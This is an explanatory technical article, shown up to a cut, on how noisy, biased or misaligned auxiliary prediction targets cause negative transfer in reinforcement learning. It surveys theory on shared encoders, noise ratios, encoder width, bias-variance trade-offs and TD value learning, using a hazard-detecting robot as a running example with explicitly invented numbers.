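# Negative transfer from noisy, biased or misaligned auxiliary prediction targets

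## Auxiliary heads, shared encoders and three ways a target can be wrong

An auxiliary target is an extra quantity that a neural network learns to predict alongside its main task, in the hope of improving performance on that task. The two predictions share much of the network, so learning the extra target also changes the internal features used for the main task. Auxiliary targets are common in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The agent typically learns a policy, which assigns a probability to each available action, and a value function, which estimates future reward from the current situation. Predicting something else as well, such as the depth of the scene ahead or whether a collision is near, often speeds up the learning of both.

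A drawback of sharing layers is that a wrong or irrelevant extra target can harm the policy and the value function. Researchers call it negative transfer when the main task ends up worse than it would have been without the extra target.

Auxiliary prediction targets are older than deep learning. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, traces them to 1990, when Suddarth and Kergosien used "hints" to speed up networks learning simple logical problems. Researchers have since trained agents to predict the presence of enemies in a video game, the depth of a scene, and how close an episode is to its end. Roy also reports a 2016 comparison in which Mirowski and colleagues found that a navigating agent did significantly better when it had to predict depth than when it received the depth map as an additional input. The benefit of a target can therefore exceed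 that of the information it contains, most likely because predicting it changes the features the network learns.

### The network and its joint loss

The network has a shared encoder and several heads. The encoder is a stack of layers with parameters $\theta$ that turns an observation $x$, such as a camera image, into a list of numbers $h$, called features. Each head is a small set of output layers with its own parameters. The policy head turns $h$ into action probabilities, the value head uses $h$ to estimate future reward, and the auxiliary head uses $h$ to predict the extra target.

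Training lowers a single number, the total loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{main}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{aux}}$$

The main loss combines the errors of the policy and value heads, and the auxiliary loss measures the error of the auxiliary head. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the auxiliary target counts. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) gives the same formula for several auxiliary heads, each with its own weight.

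At every training step, an algorithm computes the gradient of the total loss, which shows how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and shifts the parameters so as to lower it. The losses do not all reach the same parameters:

| Parameters | Policy loss | Value loss | Auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared encoder | yes | yes | yes, multiplied by $\lambda$ |
| Policy head | yes | no | no |
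| Value head | no | yes | no |
| Auxiliary head | no | no | yes, multiplied by $\lambda$ |

A wrong auxiliary label therefore affects the policy and value heads only through the shared encoder. The encoder's gradient is $\nabla_\theta L_{\text{main}} + \lambda \nabla_\theta L_{\text{aux}}$, so the label changes the features that both heads take as input.

Suppose an auxiliary head answers a yes-or-no question using a single linear layer with weights $w$, and outputs a probability $q$ that the answer is yes. With the standard cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the features is $(q - y)\,w$, where $y$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the true answer is yes and the network already gives it a probability of 90%, a correct label produces a factor of −0.1. A wrong label produces +0.9, which is nine times as large and in the opposite direction, so wrong labels produce the largest gradients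 on examples the network already gets right.

Designers can block this path by detaching the head, so that it takes the shared features as input but sends no gradient back to the encoder. A bad label then harms only the head, though the encoder also gains nothing from a good one. Current systems often leave the path open. *Learning to Fold* (2026) describes a prizewinning entry in the LeHome Challenge, a robot competition. The entry's policy has auxiliary heads that all send gradients into its vision-language backbone, with small loss weights to keep them from dominating. Some of those heads predict success and completion and also serve as the value function, so a wrong label there would damage both the shared features and the value estimates.

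### Why designers add auxiliary heads

The best-known early example is UNREAL, an agent that Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (2016). It builds on A3C, then a leading algorithm, which trains a policy and a value function from many copies of the agent running in parallel. UNREAL adds three weighted terms to A3C's loss. The first trains the agent to find actions that change the pixels in each cell of a grid laid over the image. The second trains it to predict, from three recent frames, whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. The third repeats the value training on stored experience.

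The agent used reward prediction only to train its shared features. Rewards were rare, so Jaderberg and colleagues rebalanced the prediction examples until half of them contained one. They argued that this could bias the features without biasing the policy or the value function, since neither used the prediction itself. The argument holds for the quantities that the policy and value heads learn to estimate, but it doesn't rule out harm from worse features.

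UNREAL, which adds auxiliary tasks to A3C, was tested on 13 levels of Labyrinth, a first-person 3D game. The mean score rose from 54% of expert human performance with A3C alone to 87%, and the median from 45% to 92%. (The paper describes the mean as more than doubling, but only the median did.) UNREAL also reached A3C's best score about ten times faster on average. On three of the levels, Jaderberg and colleagues also tried reconstructing the input image, a target that was correct in every pixel. Learning started faster, but the final scores were lower than with plain A3C. They had retuned the auxiliary weight for each level, so a poorly chosen weight is an unlikely cause. They hypothesized that reconstruction puts too much focus on irrelevant parts of the image, since rewarding objects are rarely in view.

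Designers still add such heads for reasons that UNREAL illustrates. A robot that earns reward only at its destination may take thousands of steps without feedback, while an auxiliary target can supply an error to learn from at every step. Sherstan and Hernandez-Leal (2020), in *Work in Progress*, showed how much this can matter in VizDoom, another first-person game. When they shortened the sequence of experience used for each update from 128 steps to 8, the agent stopped learning. Adding a head that predicted present and future images restored its performance, and in some cases raised it above the original. On one scenario, they also tried running enough parallel copies of the agent to give each update as much data as before. This did not help, so the head did more than make up for a smaller batch.

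An auxiliary loss may also make value learning more stable. According to *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025), sparse reward can provide too little signal for value learning to form meaningful features, and its auxiliary loss mattered most when each update used few samples. *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adopts the same loss, which trains the value network to predict its own future features, and credits it with a more stable value function, but does not independently test the loss.

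The remaining motive is safety. In *Modernising Reinforcement Learning-Based Navigation for Embodied Semantic Scene Graph Generation*, Küble, Hüller and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated indoor agent to explore rooms and map the objects in them. In addition to policy and value heads, the agent had a head that predicted collisions, trained on labels from the simulator's record of which movements succeeded. Adding depth sensing together with this head mainly improved collision-free movement and left the completeness of the maps largely unchanged. Because the two were added together, the improvement cannot be attributed to the head alone. The head connects directly to the layers that process depth and bypasses the agent's memory, so a faulty collision label could distort the depth features but not the rest of the network.

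Echchahed and Castro note that no theory guarantees that an auxiliary task will help the main one, and that the auxiliary weight needs tuning. But the target can influence which distinctions the encoder keeps. In *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations* (2025), an encoder received pictures of zero to eight objects, and each action added or removed one object. When trained only to predict its own next features, the encoder collapsed every picture into a single cluster. When also trained on an auxiliary target, it formed nine separate clusters, matching the number of possible counts. A target with this much influence can also lead the encoder to keep the wrong distinctions.

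### A hazard label and three faulty versions of it

A mobile robot that carries goods through a building might have the main task of reaching its destination and an auxiliary head that predicts "hazard within the next few steps". A hazard could be a stairwell, a wet floor or a moving forklift. The designer hopes that training on this target will help the encoder learn features that the policy and value function can use to avoid hazards.

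Labels of this kind are easy to compute after the fact. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) computes them for simulated cars by working backwards through each recorded drive. A moment at which the car crashes or leaves the road is labelled 0, the moment before it 1, the one before that 2, and so on up to a fixed limit. The robot's label needs only two values, near and not near. However, a label computed this way records what the robot went on to do, so the same open stairwell counts as a hazard on a run where the robot drove into it but not on a run where it turned away.

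Unlike the robot's designer, Keswani and Bhattacharyya use a separate network to make the prediction and give it to the policy as an additional input, so the two share no encoder. Even with accurate labels taken directly from the simulator, the results were mixed. On one driving dataset, the cost of crashes and off-road driving fell for four of the five algorithms they tried. On the other, one algorithm's cost rose from 2.49 to 5.17, although it also reached its destination more often.

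Now let the robot's label go wrong in three ways.

If a logging fault reverses one label in five at random, whatever the camera shows, the result is a *noisy target*, meaning one whose errors are unrelated to the input. The network cannot predict from the image which labels are wrong, so it can learn the errors only by memorising individual examples. With enough data, the errors tend to average out under conditions that have been specified theoretically.

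**Hazards missed in poor light.** The labels come from a camera-based detector that works well in bright corridors but misses most hazards in dim ones. This is a *biased target*, because its errors depend systematically on the input or the context. Since the detector labels nearly all dark scenes "no hazard", brightness helps predict the label, and the auxiliary loss encourages the encoder to treat a dark stairwell like a dark empty corridor. Training on more data from the same detector strengthens this association.

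Someone built the labels by searching the images for yellow warning tape, because tape surrounds most hazards in the training building. The labels identify the tape correctly, but they are a *misaligned target*, meaning that they are accurate about something other than what the designer or the main task needs. The encoder learns to detect tape very well, which may help in that building but will not help at an unmarked loading dock.

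The boundary between biased and misaligned targets is not sharp. The tape label could be described as a hazard label that is wrong wherever tape and hazards don't coincide. The distinction is still useful for choosing a repair. Better labels for dim corridors would fix the detector's bias, but checking the tape labels for errors would not reveal the misalignment, because they are accurate as labels for tape.

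### Lost benefit and negative transfer

If the robot does worse with a faulty label than with a good one, the faulty label may have done harm or may only have failed to help. A designer who confuses the two could throw out a harmless target or keep a damaging one.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ForkMerge*, supply the definitions that separate them. The single-task baseline is the same network trained on the main task alone. For a training method $\mathcal{A}$ and an auxiliary weight $\lambda$, the transfer gain is

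$$TG(\lambda, \mathcal{A}) = P_{\text{joint}}(\lambda, \mathcal{A}) - P_{\text{single}}$$

where $P$ measures performance on the main task, with the auxiliary target in the first term and without it in the second. Weak negative transfer occurs when the gain is below zero at the weight in use. Strong negative transfer occurs when the gain stays below zero at every positive weight, that is, when $\max_{\lambda>0} TG(\lambda, \mathcal{A}) < 0$. What separates the two in practice is that a better weight may remove the weak kind and cannot remove the strong kind. Lost benefit is a different outcome again: the gain shrinks towards zero and stops there.

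Taken literally, the strong condition is very hard to meet, because a weight close enough to zero leaves the network almost at its baseline. A sensible reading is that every weight worth trying reduced performance. Whether transfer counts as negative also depends on the choice of $P$. Image reconstruction in the UNREAL experiments had a positive gain if $P$ is early progress and a negative one if $P$ is the final score.

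The following scores are invented. They give the percentage of trips that the robot completes safely, and the single-task baseline is 70.

| Auxiliary target (invented scores) | $\lambda$ = 0.01 | $\lambda$ = 0.1 | $\lambda$ = 1 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate label | 72 | 78 | 75 | Positive transfer |
| Faulty label A | 70 | 71 | 70 | Lost benefit |
| Faulty label B | 71 | 73 | 62 | Weak negative transfer at $\lambda$ = 1 |
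| Faulty label C | 69 | 64 | 55 | Strong negative transfer over the weights tried |

At the middle weight, label A scores seven points below the accurate label, but this gap looks less serious when compared with the baseline of 70. A designer who tested only one weight could find label B helpful or harmful, depending on the weight. The labels have letters instead of fault names because it takes experiments to establish which of the three faults behaves like A, B or C, and the answer may differ between networks.

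Measuring small gains also requires repeated runs. Sherstan and Hernandez-Leal trained their VizDoom agent ten times without any auxiliary target, using 32-step updates and changing only the random seed. Six runs stalled early and four kept improving. With a single run, their baseline could have landed in either group, and the seed might have determined whether an auxiliary target appeared to help or hurt.

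A faulty target can push the main score below the baseline in several ways. Label errors add noise to the encoder's gradient, which slows learning of the features that the policy and value function need. Because the encoder has limited capacity, features that serve only the auxiliary target can crowd out or weaken those that serve the main task. The policy may also come to rely on a feature that accompanies danger throughout training, such as yellow tape, and then fail to recognize danger in a building without it.

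## Theory of random noise and of targets that point elsewhere

In simple mathematical models, a faulty auxiliary label can affect a shared encoder in two ways. Random errors make the encoder's weights fluctuate around the right solution, which is harmless if the auxiliary loss has a small enough coefficient. A label that represents something else shifts the solution itself, so performance on the main task can remain worse however much data the network is trained on.

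### A noisy target in a teacher-student model

In *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning*, the most recent and most exact result on noise, Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella (2026) calculated how noise in an auxiliary label changes the final error on the main task. They used a teacher-student setup, in which one network (the teacher) generates the labels and another (the student) learns from them. Because they knew the teacher's weights, they could calculate the student's error from how far its weights were from the teacher's, without a held-out test set.

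The teacher and student networks each have a shared layer of hidden units and two outputs, one for the main task and one for the auxiliary target. Each output is a weighted sum of the hidden units. The correlation $\rho$ between the two sets of output weights measures how closely the tasks are related. At $\rho = 1$ the outputs are the same function, and at $\rho = 0$ they combine the hidden units in unrelated ways. The exact formula applies to a linear network whose output weights already match the teacher's, so only the shared layer learns. The student sees a fresh random input at every step, and both of its labels contain zero-mean random noise.

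Let $\lambda$ be the auxiliary weight, as before (the paper calls it $\beta$), and let $\delta$ be the standard deviation of the auxiliary noise divided by that of the main noise. For a small learning rate, the main error relative to the single-task baseline is

$$\frac{\epsilon_{\text{main}}}{\epsilon_0} = 1 - \rho^2\,\frac{\lambda\,(1 - \lambda\delta^2)}{1 + \lambda}$$

A value below 1 means that the auxiliary target helped. Whether it helps depends only on the sign of $1 - \lambda\delta^2$, so harm begins once the weight exceeds $1/\delta^2$. The error is lowest at

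$$\lambda^* = \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{\delta^2}} - 1$$

The correlation $\rho$ appears in neither threshold. It determines how much the auxiliary target helps or harms, but a designer who knew the two noise levels could choose the best weight without knowing how closely the tasks were related.

The formula gives these values for two fairly similar tasks, with $\rho = 0.8$:

| Noise ratio $\delta$ | Best weight | Change in main error at best weight | Change in main error at weight 0.414 | Harm begins above weight |
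|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.236 | −24% | −17% | 4 |
| 1 | 0.414 | −11% | −11% | 1 |
| 2 | 0.118 | −3.6% | +12% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.054 | −1.7% | +51% | 0.11 |

If a designer tuned the weight to 0.414 on clean labels and then switched to a labelling process with three times the noise, the main error would rise from 11% below the baseline to 51% above it. Cutting the weight to 0.054 would bring the error back to slightly below the baseline.

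In this model, unbiased noise causes only weak negative transfer. Milanesio and colleagues point out that some nonzero weight always improves on the baseline, even when the auxiliary label is noisier than the main one. The exception is $\rho = 0$, where the auxiliary target has no effect at any weight. But the improvement shrinks quickly as the noise grows. For large $\delta$, the formula implies a best possible reduction of about $\rho^2/4\delta^2$, which is 0.16% for $\rho = 0.8$ and ten times the noise. Few experiments could detect a gain that small, so a very noisy target would look like a case of lost benefit at its best weight and like a harmful target at most others.

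### Where the help and the harm come from

The student's learning rate stays constant in this model, so its weights never settle. Each noisy label pushes them slightly off the optimum, and later examples pull them back. The single-task error $\epsilon_0$ is the average error these fluctuations cause, and it is proportional to the learning rate times the variance of the label noise.

An auxiliary label adds a second pull towards the optimum and its own noise. The pull grows in proportion to the weight $\lambda$, while the variance of the added noise grows in proportion to $\lambda^2\delta^2$. The noise therefore has a larger effect than the pull only when the weight is large.

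In the simplest case, the two tasks are identical and their labels are equally noisy. Training on both labels is then equivalent to training on one label with a learning rate $1 + \lambda$ times as large and a noise variance multiplied by $(1 + \lambda^2)/(1 + \lambda)^2$. Setting $\lambda = 1$ averages the two labels, which halves the noise variance but also doubles the learning rate, so the error is exactly the same as when training on one label alone.

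This dependence on the learning rate matters for interpreting experiments. The same network could get an 11% reduction in error from an 11% lower learning rate, though it would train more slowly. Milanesio and colleagues also analysed a common alternative in which the two weights must add up to 1, so raising the auxiliary weight lowers the main one. With $\rho = 0.8$ and equal noise, their formula for this case gives a best auxiliary weight of 0.64 and an error 53% below the baseline. Yet the error also falls when $\rho = 0$ and the auxiliary target provides no useful information, because the lower main weight makes the network learn the main task in smaller steps. An experimenter who shifts weight from the main loss to the auxiliary loss should therefore retune the learning rate of the single-task baseline, or they may attribute the effect of smaller steps to the auxiliary target.

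The same reasoning makes the 51% figure less alarming. It is a percentage of an error that shrinks towards zero as the learning rate does, so gradually lowering the learning rate would also reduce the harm.

We only partly know how much of this carries over to nonlinear networks. For two common nonlinear activation functions, Milanesio and colleagues solved an equation that balances the pull towards the optimum against the noise, and its predictions matched their simulations at a learning rate of 0.01. With equal noise and equal weights, the main error again equalled the baseline. But the best weight was not always 0.414 and depended on more than $\rho$. They varied the noise ratio only in the linear network, so no threshold like the one at $1/\delta^2$ has been confirmed for nonlinear networks.

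In their simulations, an auxiliary target also helped training get near the optimum from more random starting points, a benefit that the formula leaves out. Of 900 combinations of teacher and starting point, 457 got there without an auxiliary target and 825 with one at a weight of 0.414. The labels in this comparison were equally noisy, so it does not show whether a much noisier target would help in the same way.

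Random reversals of a yes-or-no hazard label are not quite the zero-average noise of the model. If one label in five is wrong, a scene that is certainly dangerous has an average label of 0.8, and a certainly safe one has an average of 0.2. The averages move closer together but keep their order, and an auxiliary head that is free to rescale its output can absorb the change. (Theorists describe such errors with a transition matrix, a table of the chances that each true label turns into each recorded one.)

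### The assumption that carries the result

All of these results depend on the two tasks having the same optimum. A single teacher generates both labels, and the student has as many hidden units as the teacher. When the student's shared layer matches the teacher's, the student predicts both targets as well as possible. Milanesio and colleagues note that the auxiliary loss therefore doesn't move the solution and always pulls the student in the right direction.

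The assumption is reasonable for the hazard label that is flipped one time in five, because that label still describes hazards. It fails for the tape label and for the detector that misses hazards in dim corridors. In both cases the auxiliary loss pulls the encoder towards a different solution from the one the main task needs, and an encoder without the capacity for both will learn a compromise between them.

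A low $\rho$ in the teacher-student model does not represent this situation, because it means that the two outputs combine the hidden units differently but all the units they need are present.

### An encoder with room for one feature

In an example with invented numbers, suppose the robot's observation consists of two independent quantities, each with mean zero and variance 1. The first, $x_1$, is the nearness of a drop, and the second, $x_2$, is the amount of yellow tape in view. The main target is $x_1$ alone. The auxiliary label is $0.5\,x_1 + 0.87\,x_2$, which depends mostly on the tape. As directions in the plane, the two targets are 60° apart. Neither label has noise, and data is unlimited.

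The encoder computes a single feature, $h = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, where the vector $w$ has length 1. Each head multiplies $h by the number that best fits its target. If the angle between $w$ and a target's direction is $\theta$, the best head explains a share $\cos^2\theta$ of that target's variance and leaves the remaining $\sin^2\theta$ as error.

Training then amounts to choosing the direction of $w$. Write $a$ for the main direction and $b$ for the auxiliary one. The share of the main target that the feature explains is $(a \cdot w)^2$, which equals $w^\top (a a^\top) w$, where $a a^\top$ is the outer product of $a$ with itself, a 2-by-2 matrix. Minimising the total loss therefore means maximising

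$$w^\top \left( a a^\top + \lambda\, b b^\top \right) w$$

The direction that does so is the top eigenvector of the matrix in brackets, the direction the matrix stretches most. At $\lambda = 1$ the two targets count equally, so the feature lies halfway between them, 30° from each.

| Auxiliary weight $\lambda$ | Angle between feature and main target | Main error | Auxiliary error |
|---|---|---|---|
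| 0 | 0° | 0% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 2.6° | 0.2% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 15° | 6.7% | 50% |
| 1 | 30° | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 45° | 50% | 6.7% |

The main error is zero without the auxiliary target, so any positive weight on it makes the main task worse. This meets the strict definition of strong negative transfer, although at a weight of 0.01 the error is only about 0.002%, too small to notice.

The usual remedies for noise do not help in this example. More data cannot reduce the error, because the figures are already for unlimited data. A lower learning rate would only bring the encoder closer to the wrong direction, and the labels contain no errors to clean. Adding random noise to the auxiliary label would also leave the table unchanged, because with unlimited data the noise adds the same constant to the auxiliary loss for every feature direction.

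With a second feature, the encoder can keep both $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the main head can use $x_1$ alone and the main error is zero at every weight.

The auxiliary label that is partly about hazards does some damage to the main task at every weight. If the label instead depended on tape alone, at 90° to the main target, it would do no damage until it outweighed the main task, at a weight above 1. The single feature would then switch entirely to the auxiliary target, and the main error would jump from 0% to 100%.

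Experiments with image classifiers have produced curves of both shapes, one with a useful range of weights and one without. Jiang and colleagues used DomainNet, which contains images of the same kinds of object in several visual styles. When they added photographs as auxiliary data for classifying paintings, the transfer gain rose and then fell as the share of photographs grew, much as in the teacher-student model. When they added photographs for classifying quick line sketches, the gain fell from the start, as it does with the single feature. With the two tasks weighted equally, 23 of 30 pairings of styles showed negative transfer. These results resemble the theory only in the shape of the curves, because the DomainNet tasks differed in their images, whereas the example has two labels for the same observation.

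### How wide the encoder should be

The one-feature encoder is a special case of a theorem by Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*. The theorem covers a linear encoder with $r$ features and several tasks with the same inputs but different labels. The best encoder keeps the $r$ directions that account for most of the weighted sum of the labels' outer products. A task whose direction is not among them loses accuracy, however good its labels are.

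Wu and colleagues also showed that if the encoder has at least as many features as there are tasks, and each task has a single output, there is a solution in which every task gets exactly the predictor it would have learned alone. In that solution, the tasks neither interfere with nor help each other. They concluded that designers have to restrict the shared layers to get any benefit from sharing, but that restricting them too far risks harm.

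In the teacher-student model, an auxiliary target helps even though the shared layer has room for both tasks. This appears to contradict the result of Wu and colleagues, but the two analyses describe different moments in training. Wu and colleagues studied the exact minimum of the loss on a fixed set of examples, where an auxiliary target doesn't help a wide encoder. In the model of Milanesio and colleagues, the student network keeps moving around its optimum, and the auxiliary target helps by keeping it closer to that optimum.

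Wu and colleagues tested the effect of width on six text classification tasks with an LSTM, a type of network that processes a sentence word by word. The best shared network had a width of 100, while the six best single-task networks had a combined width of 1,205. Average accuracy was 85.1% with sharing and 82.6% without. But accuracy fell on two tasks, from 85.7% to 78.7% for recognising the type of a question and from 91.5% to 89.5% for telling subjective sentences from objective ones. The experimenters chose the width that suited the six tasks together, whereas a designer with one main task would want the width that suits that task.

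One of the two parts of task similarity in this theory is the angle between the tasks' directions. Its sign doesn't matter, because a head can multiply a feature by a negative number. For example, a hazard label that rises as expected reward falls can still help the model learn the right feature. *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning in deep linear networks* (2018) also concludes that transfer depends on whether two tasks rely on the same input features, not on the outputs each task requires for them.

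Transfer also depends on how the inputs vary. Wu and colleagues simulated a target task and two possible auxiliary tasks whose directions were almost the same as the target's, with a cosine of 0.96. Adding auxiliary data helped when its inputs varied along the same directions as the target's, but otherwise did harm at first and helped only once there was much more of it. An auxiliary head that uses the robot's own observations avoids this problem, but hazard labels from another building, with different lighting and floors, might not.

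The theorem about width is hard to reconcile with large modern networks. Their encoders usually have far more features than tasks, so the theorem implies that the tasks should not interfere. Yet negative transfer persists in applications, according to *Characterization of Transfer Using Multi-task Learning Curves* (2025), which describes the theory of networks with shared hidden layers as an active area of research. One possible reason is that training does not always find a solution that suits both tasks, even when one exists. *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning in deep linear networks* shows that deep linear networks learn the more important structure in their data first, so a heavily weighted auxiliary target could shape the early features even when the encoder has enough features for every task. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they analyze much smaller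 encoders than theories of very large networks do, and their theorem about the best directions does not extend to nonlinear encoders.

Widening the encoder is still a useful check. If a performance loss disappears, the encoder probably lacked room. If it remains, the designer should look for another explanation.

### Bias against variance

With unlimited data, a misaligned target could only make the single feature worse. Real training sets are limited, so a slightly misaligned auxiliary target may still help if it reduces the variance of an otherwise unreliable estimate.

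*Analysis of Information Transfer from Heterogeneous Sources via Precise High-dimensional Asymptotics* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows when this trade helps the main task. Its network is also linear with one shared feature, but it is trained on limited numbers of noisy examples, and the main and auxiliary examples come from separate datasets. The paper splits the error on the main task into variance and bias. Variance is the error from learning from one particular noisy sample. Bias, in the statistical sense, is the systematic error that would remain on average over many such samples. Adding the auxiliary data always reduces the variance, and it always increases the bias unless the two tasks are identical. Transfer is positive when the variance falls by more than the bias rises.

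The outcome depends on how the distance between the tasks compares with the error that the main task would have alone. With $n$ main examples, $p$ input dimensions and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the single-task error is approximately

$$E = \frac{\sigma^2 p}{n - p}$$

Let $D$ be the expected squared distance between the weight vectors that define the two tasks. When $n$ is at least $3p$, Yang and colleagues find three cases:

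- If $D \le E$, the auxiliary data helps in any amount.
- If $D$ is between $E$ and $(n/p)\,E$, it helps up to a certain amount and hurts beyond that.
- If $D \ge (n/p)\,E$, it hurts in any amount.

In their simulations, $n$ was 300, $p$ was 100 and $\sigma$ was 0.5, so $E$ is 0.125 and the upper limit is 0.375. Their formula implies that auxiliary data helps up to about 840 examples for a distance of 0.18, and up to about 320 for a distance of 0.245.

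An auxiliary target that is safe early in a project may become harmful as main-task examples accumulate. With 300 main examples, a distance of 0.1 is below $E$, so any amount of auxiliary data helps. With 1,000 main examples, $E$ falls to 0.028, and the same target helps only up to about 310 auxiliary examples. Beyond that, the bias it adds outweighs the reduction in variance, because the main data alone already gives a fairly accurate estimate. Image reconstruction in the UNREAL experiments showed a similar pattern, though perhaps for other reasons.

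Yang and colleagues also found the middle case in nonlinear networks that classify text. They kept the main task at 1,000 examples and increased the auxiliary examples from 100 to 3,000, and accuracy on the main task rose and then fell. Based on this result, they added auxiliary data in batches and stopped when validation accuracy on the main task dropped. Over 15 pairs of tasks, this procedure matched the accuracy of ordinary training with less than 35% of the computation.

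An auxiliary head usually predicts a second label for the same observation instead of using a separate dataset. Yang and colleagues also analyze this setup, for several tasks that each consist of a common part plus an independent difference. If the differences are small compared with the single-task error, an encoder with one feature gives the lowest average error. If they are large, every encoder with fewer features than tasks has a higher average error than separate training. No intermediate width is best in either case, but this result assumes that all the tasks are equally related, which is unlikely for a value function and a few hand-picked auxiliary targets.

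Other theorists have studied designs in which each task keeps its own weights and a penalty pulls the tasks towards each other. Alrashdi, Dhifallah and Sifaou (2026), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Multi-Task Learning*, proved that for large problems this is equivalent to training each task alone with extra regularization, which consists of added loss terms that restrain the weights. The strength of these terms depends on how similar the tasks are. As a model grows, its test error can rise to a peak and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. In their simulations, this peak came at a larger model size when more tasks were combined. The analysis assumes Gaussian inputs and losses with a single valley, and the design has no shared encoder in which features could compete for capacity. Setting the penalty to zero restores single-task training, so a designer can always avoid harm by tuning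 it.

Harm in such designs often comes from assuming too much similarity between tasks. *PCA-based Multi Task Learning* (2021) attributes many failures to methods that enforce a resemblance the tasks do not have. In the method it analyses, the default labels could cause severe negative transfer, and simple changes to them prevented it. *Large Dimensional Analysis and Improvement of Multi Task Learning* (2020) likewise traces severe cases to mismatched task parameters and derives a correction from theory. Both corrections rely on an analysis of one particular, fairly simple learning method, and neither paper shows how to derive one for a deep encoder.

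Most of these results concern linear networks, whose behaviour can be calculated exactly. *Features are fate* (2024) uses such networks to study how transfer distorts learned features. It justifies the choice by noting that they reproduce many phenomena of deep learning, but cautions that they may miss effects that depend on nonlinearity or depth. Milanesio and colleagues vary the noise in the auxiliary label but keep the optimum in place, whereas Yang and colleagues move the optimum but give both tasks the same amount of noise. Neither formula covers labels that are noisier than the main task's and also have a different optimum, which a cheap hazard detector would probably produce.

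## Theory of auxiliary losses in value learning

The main tasks in the previous section had fixed labels, but a network usually learns a value function from targets that include its own earlier estimates. When reward is rare, those targets carry little information, and an auxiliary loss can largely determine what the shared encoder learns. For linear networks, theorists have worked out which features each kind of loss favours and when those features omit ones the value function needs.

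### Values and the transition matrix

Suppose the environment has $n$ states and the agent follows a fixed policy. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with a reward $t$ steps away multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. After every step, temporal-difference (TD) learning moves the estimated value of the state the agent left towards the reward plus $\gamma$ times the estimated value of the state it reached.

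The transition matrix $P$ has one row per state, which lists the probabilities of moving from that state to each of the others. If the vector $r$ holds the expected reward in each state, the values satisfy

$$V = r + \gamma P V, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = (I - \gamma P)^{-1} r$$

An eigenvector of $P$ assigns a number to each state so that the expected number after one step is the current number multiplied by a fixed factor, the eigenvalue $\mu$. A pattern that is the same in every state has eigenvalue 1. Other patterns with eigenvalues near 1 reflect properties that change slowly, such as which floor a robot is on, while patterns with eigenvalues near 0 disappear almost at once.

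If the reward is a linear combination of some eigenvectors, the value function is a combination of the same eigenvectors, each multiplied by $1/(1 - \gamma\mu)$, where $\mu$ is its eigenvalue. A linear value head on an encoder with $k$ features can be exact only if some linear combination of those features equals the value function. When $k$ is much smaller than $n$, the encoder must omit most of the eigenvectors.

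### How value learning shapes the encoder

*On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (Lyle and Rowland, 2021) showed that TD learning itself favours slow patterns. In the simplest case, where each state has its own value estimate, the error along an eigenvector of the transition matrix with eigenvalue $\mu$ shrinks at the rate $1 - \gamma\mu$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error with eigenvalue 0.3 shrinks about 70 times as fast as one with eigenvalue 1. The slow patterns therefore remain in the estimates longest, even if the environment contains no reward. Learning from complete returns, without using the next state's estimate, does not have this effect.

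When the encoder and the value head learn together, the encoder's update is the TD error multiplied by the head's weights. In an environment with almost no reward, the head can predict accurately with weights close to zero, and the encoder then stops learning unless an auxiliary head provides gradients.

Lyle and Rowland next analysed an encoder with a very large number of auxiliary value heads with fixed random weights. Without reward, the features turned towards the top eigenvectors of $P$ but shrank towards zero. Giving each head its own random reward to predict prevented this collapse. Heads that predicted values for several policies had the same effect as heads for the average policy, unless each group of heads started in a separate direction. Adding auxiliary targets therefore need not make the features more varied.

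These results depend on the heads' weights being fixed. When Lyle and Rowland let the heads learn in a small grid world, one feature first resembled a slow eigenvector and later became the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue. They also left open what happens with auxiliary targets that are not value functions, such as most hazard labels.

### Reconstruction and self-prediction

In *When does Self-Prediction help?*, Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues (2024) analysed two auxiliary prediction targets. In observation reconstruction, the network predicts the next observation from the current features. In latent self-prediction, it predicts the features that its own encoder will produce for the next state.

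In their model, the encoder is linear, all states are visited equally often and each state has its own input. Reconstruction then amounts to approximating $P$ as closely as possible with $k$ features. The best encoder keeps the top $k$ left singular vectors of $P$, which are the output directions in which the matrix has its largest effect. Under self-prediction, any set of $k$ eigenvectors is a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. But if all the eigenvalues are real and positive, every such set except the top $k$ is unstable, so a small disturbance pushes the encoder away from it.

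The two losses favour the same features when $P$ is symmetric, meaning that moving from one state to another is as likely as moving back. Otherwise they can favour different features. Voelcker and colleagues expected reconstruction to be better when it is the only loss training the encoder, because the top singular vectors are the best features when nothing is known about the reward.

Reconstruction also depends on how the observations represent the states. Applying an invertible matrix to the observations changes only the coordinates of self-prediction's stationary points, but it may change which features reconstruction favours. Consistent with this, *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025), a theoretical study outside reinforcement learning, recommends reconstruction when the irrelevant parts of the input vary little and prediction in feature space when they vary a lot.

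### A slow lamp and a fast forklift

Both losses can suppress a feature that the value function needs, meaning that the network learns it weakly or not at all because training favours another feature. The following four-state example, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen even when every target is correct.

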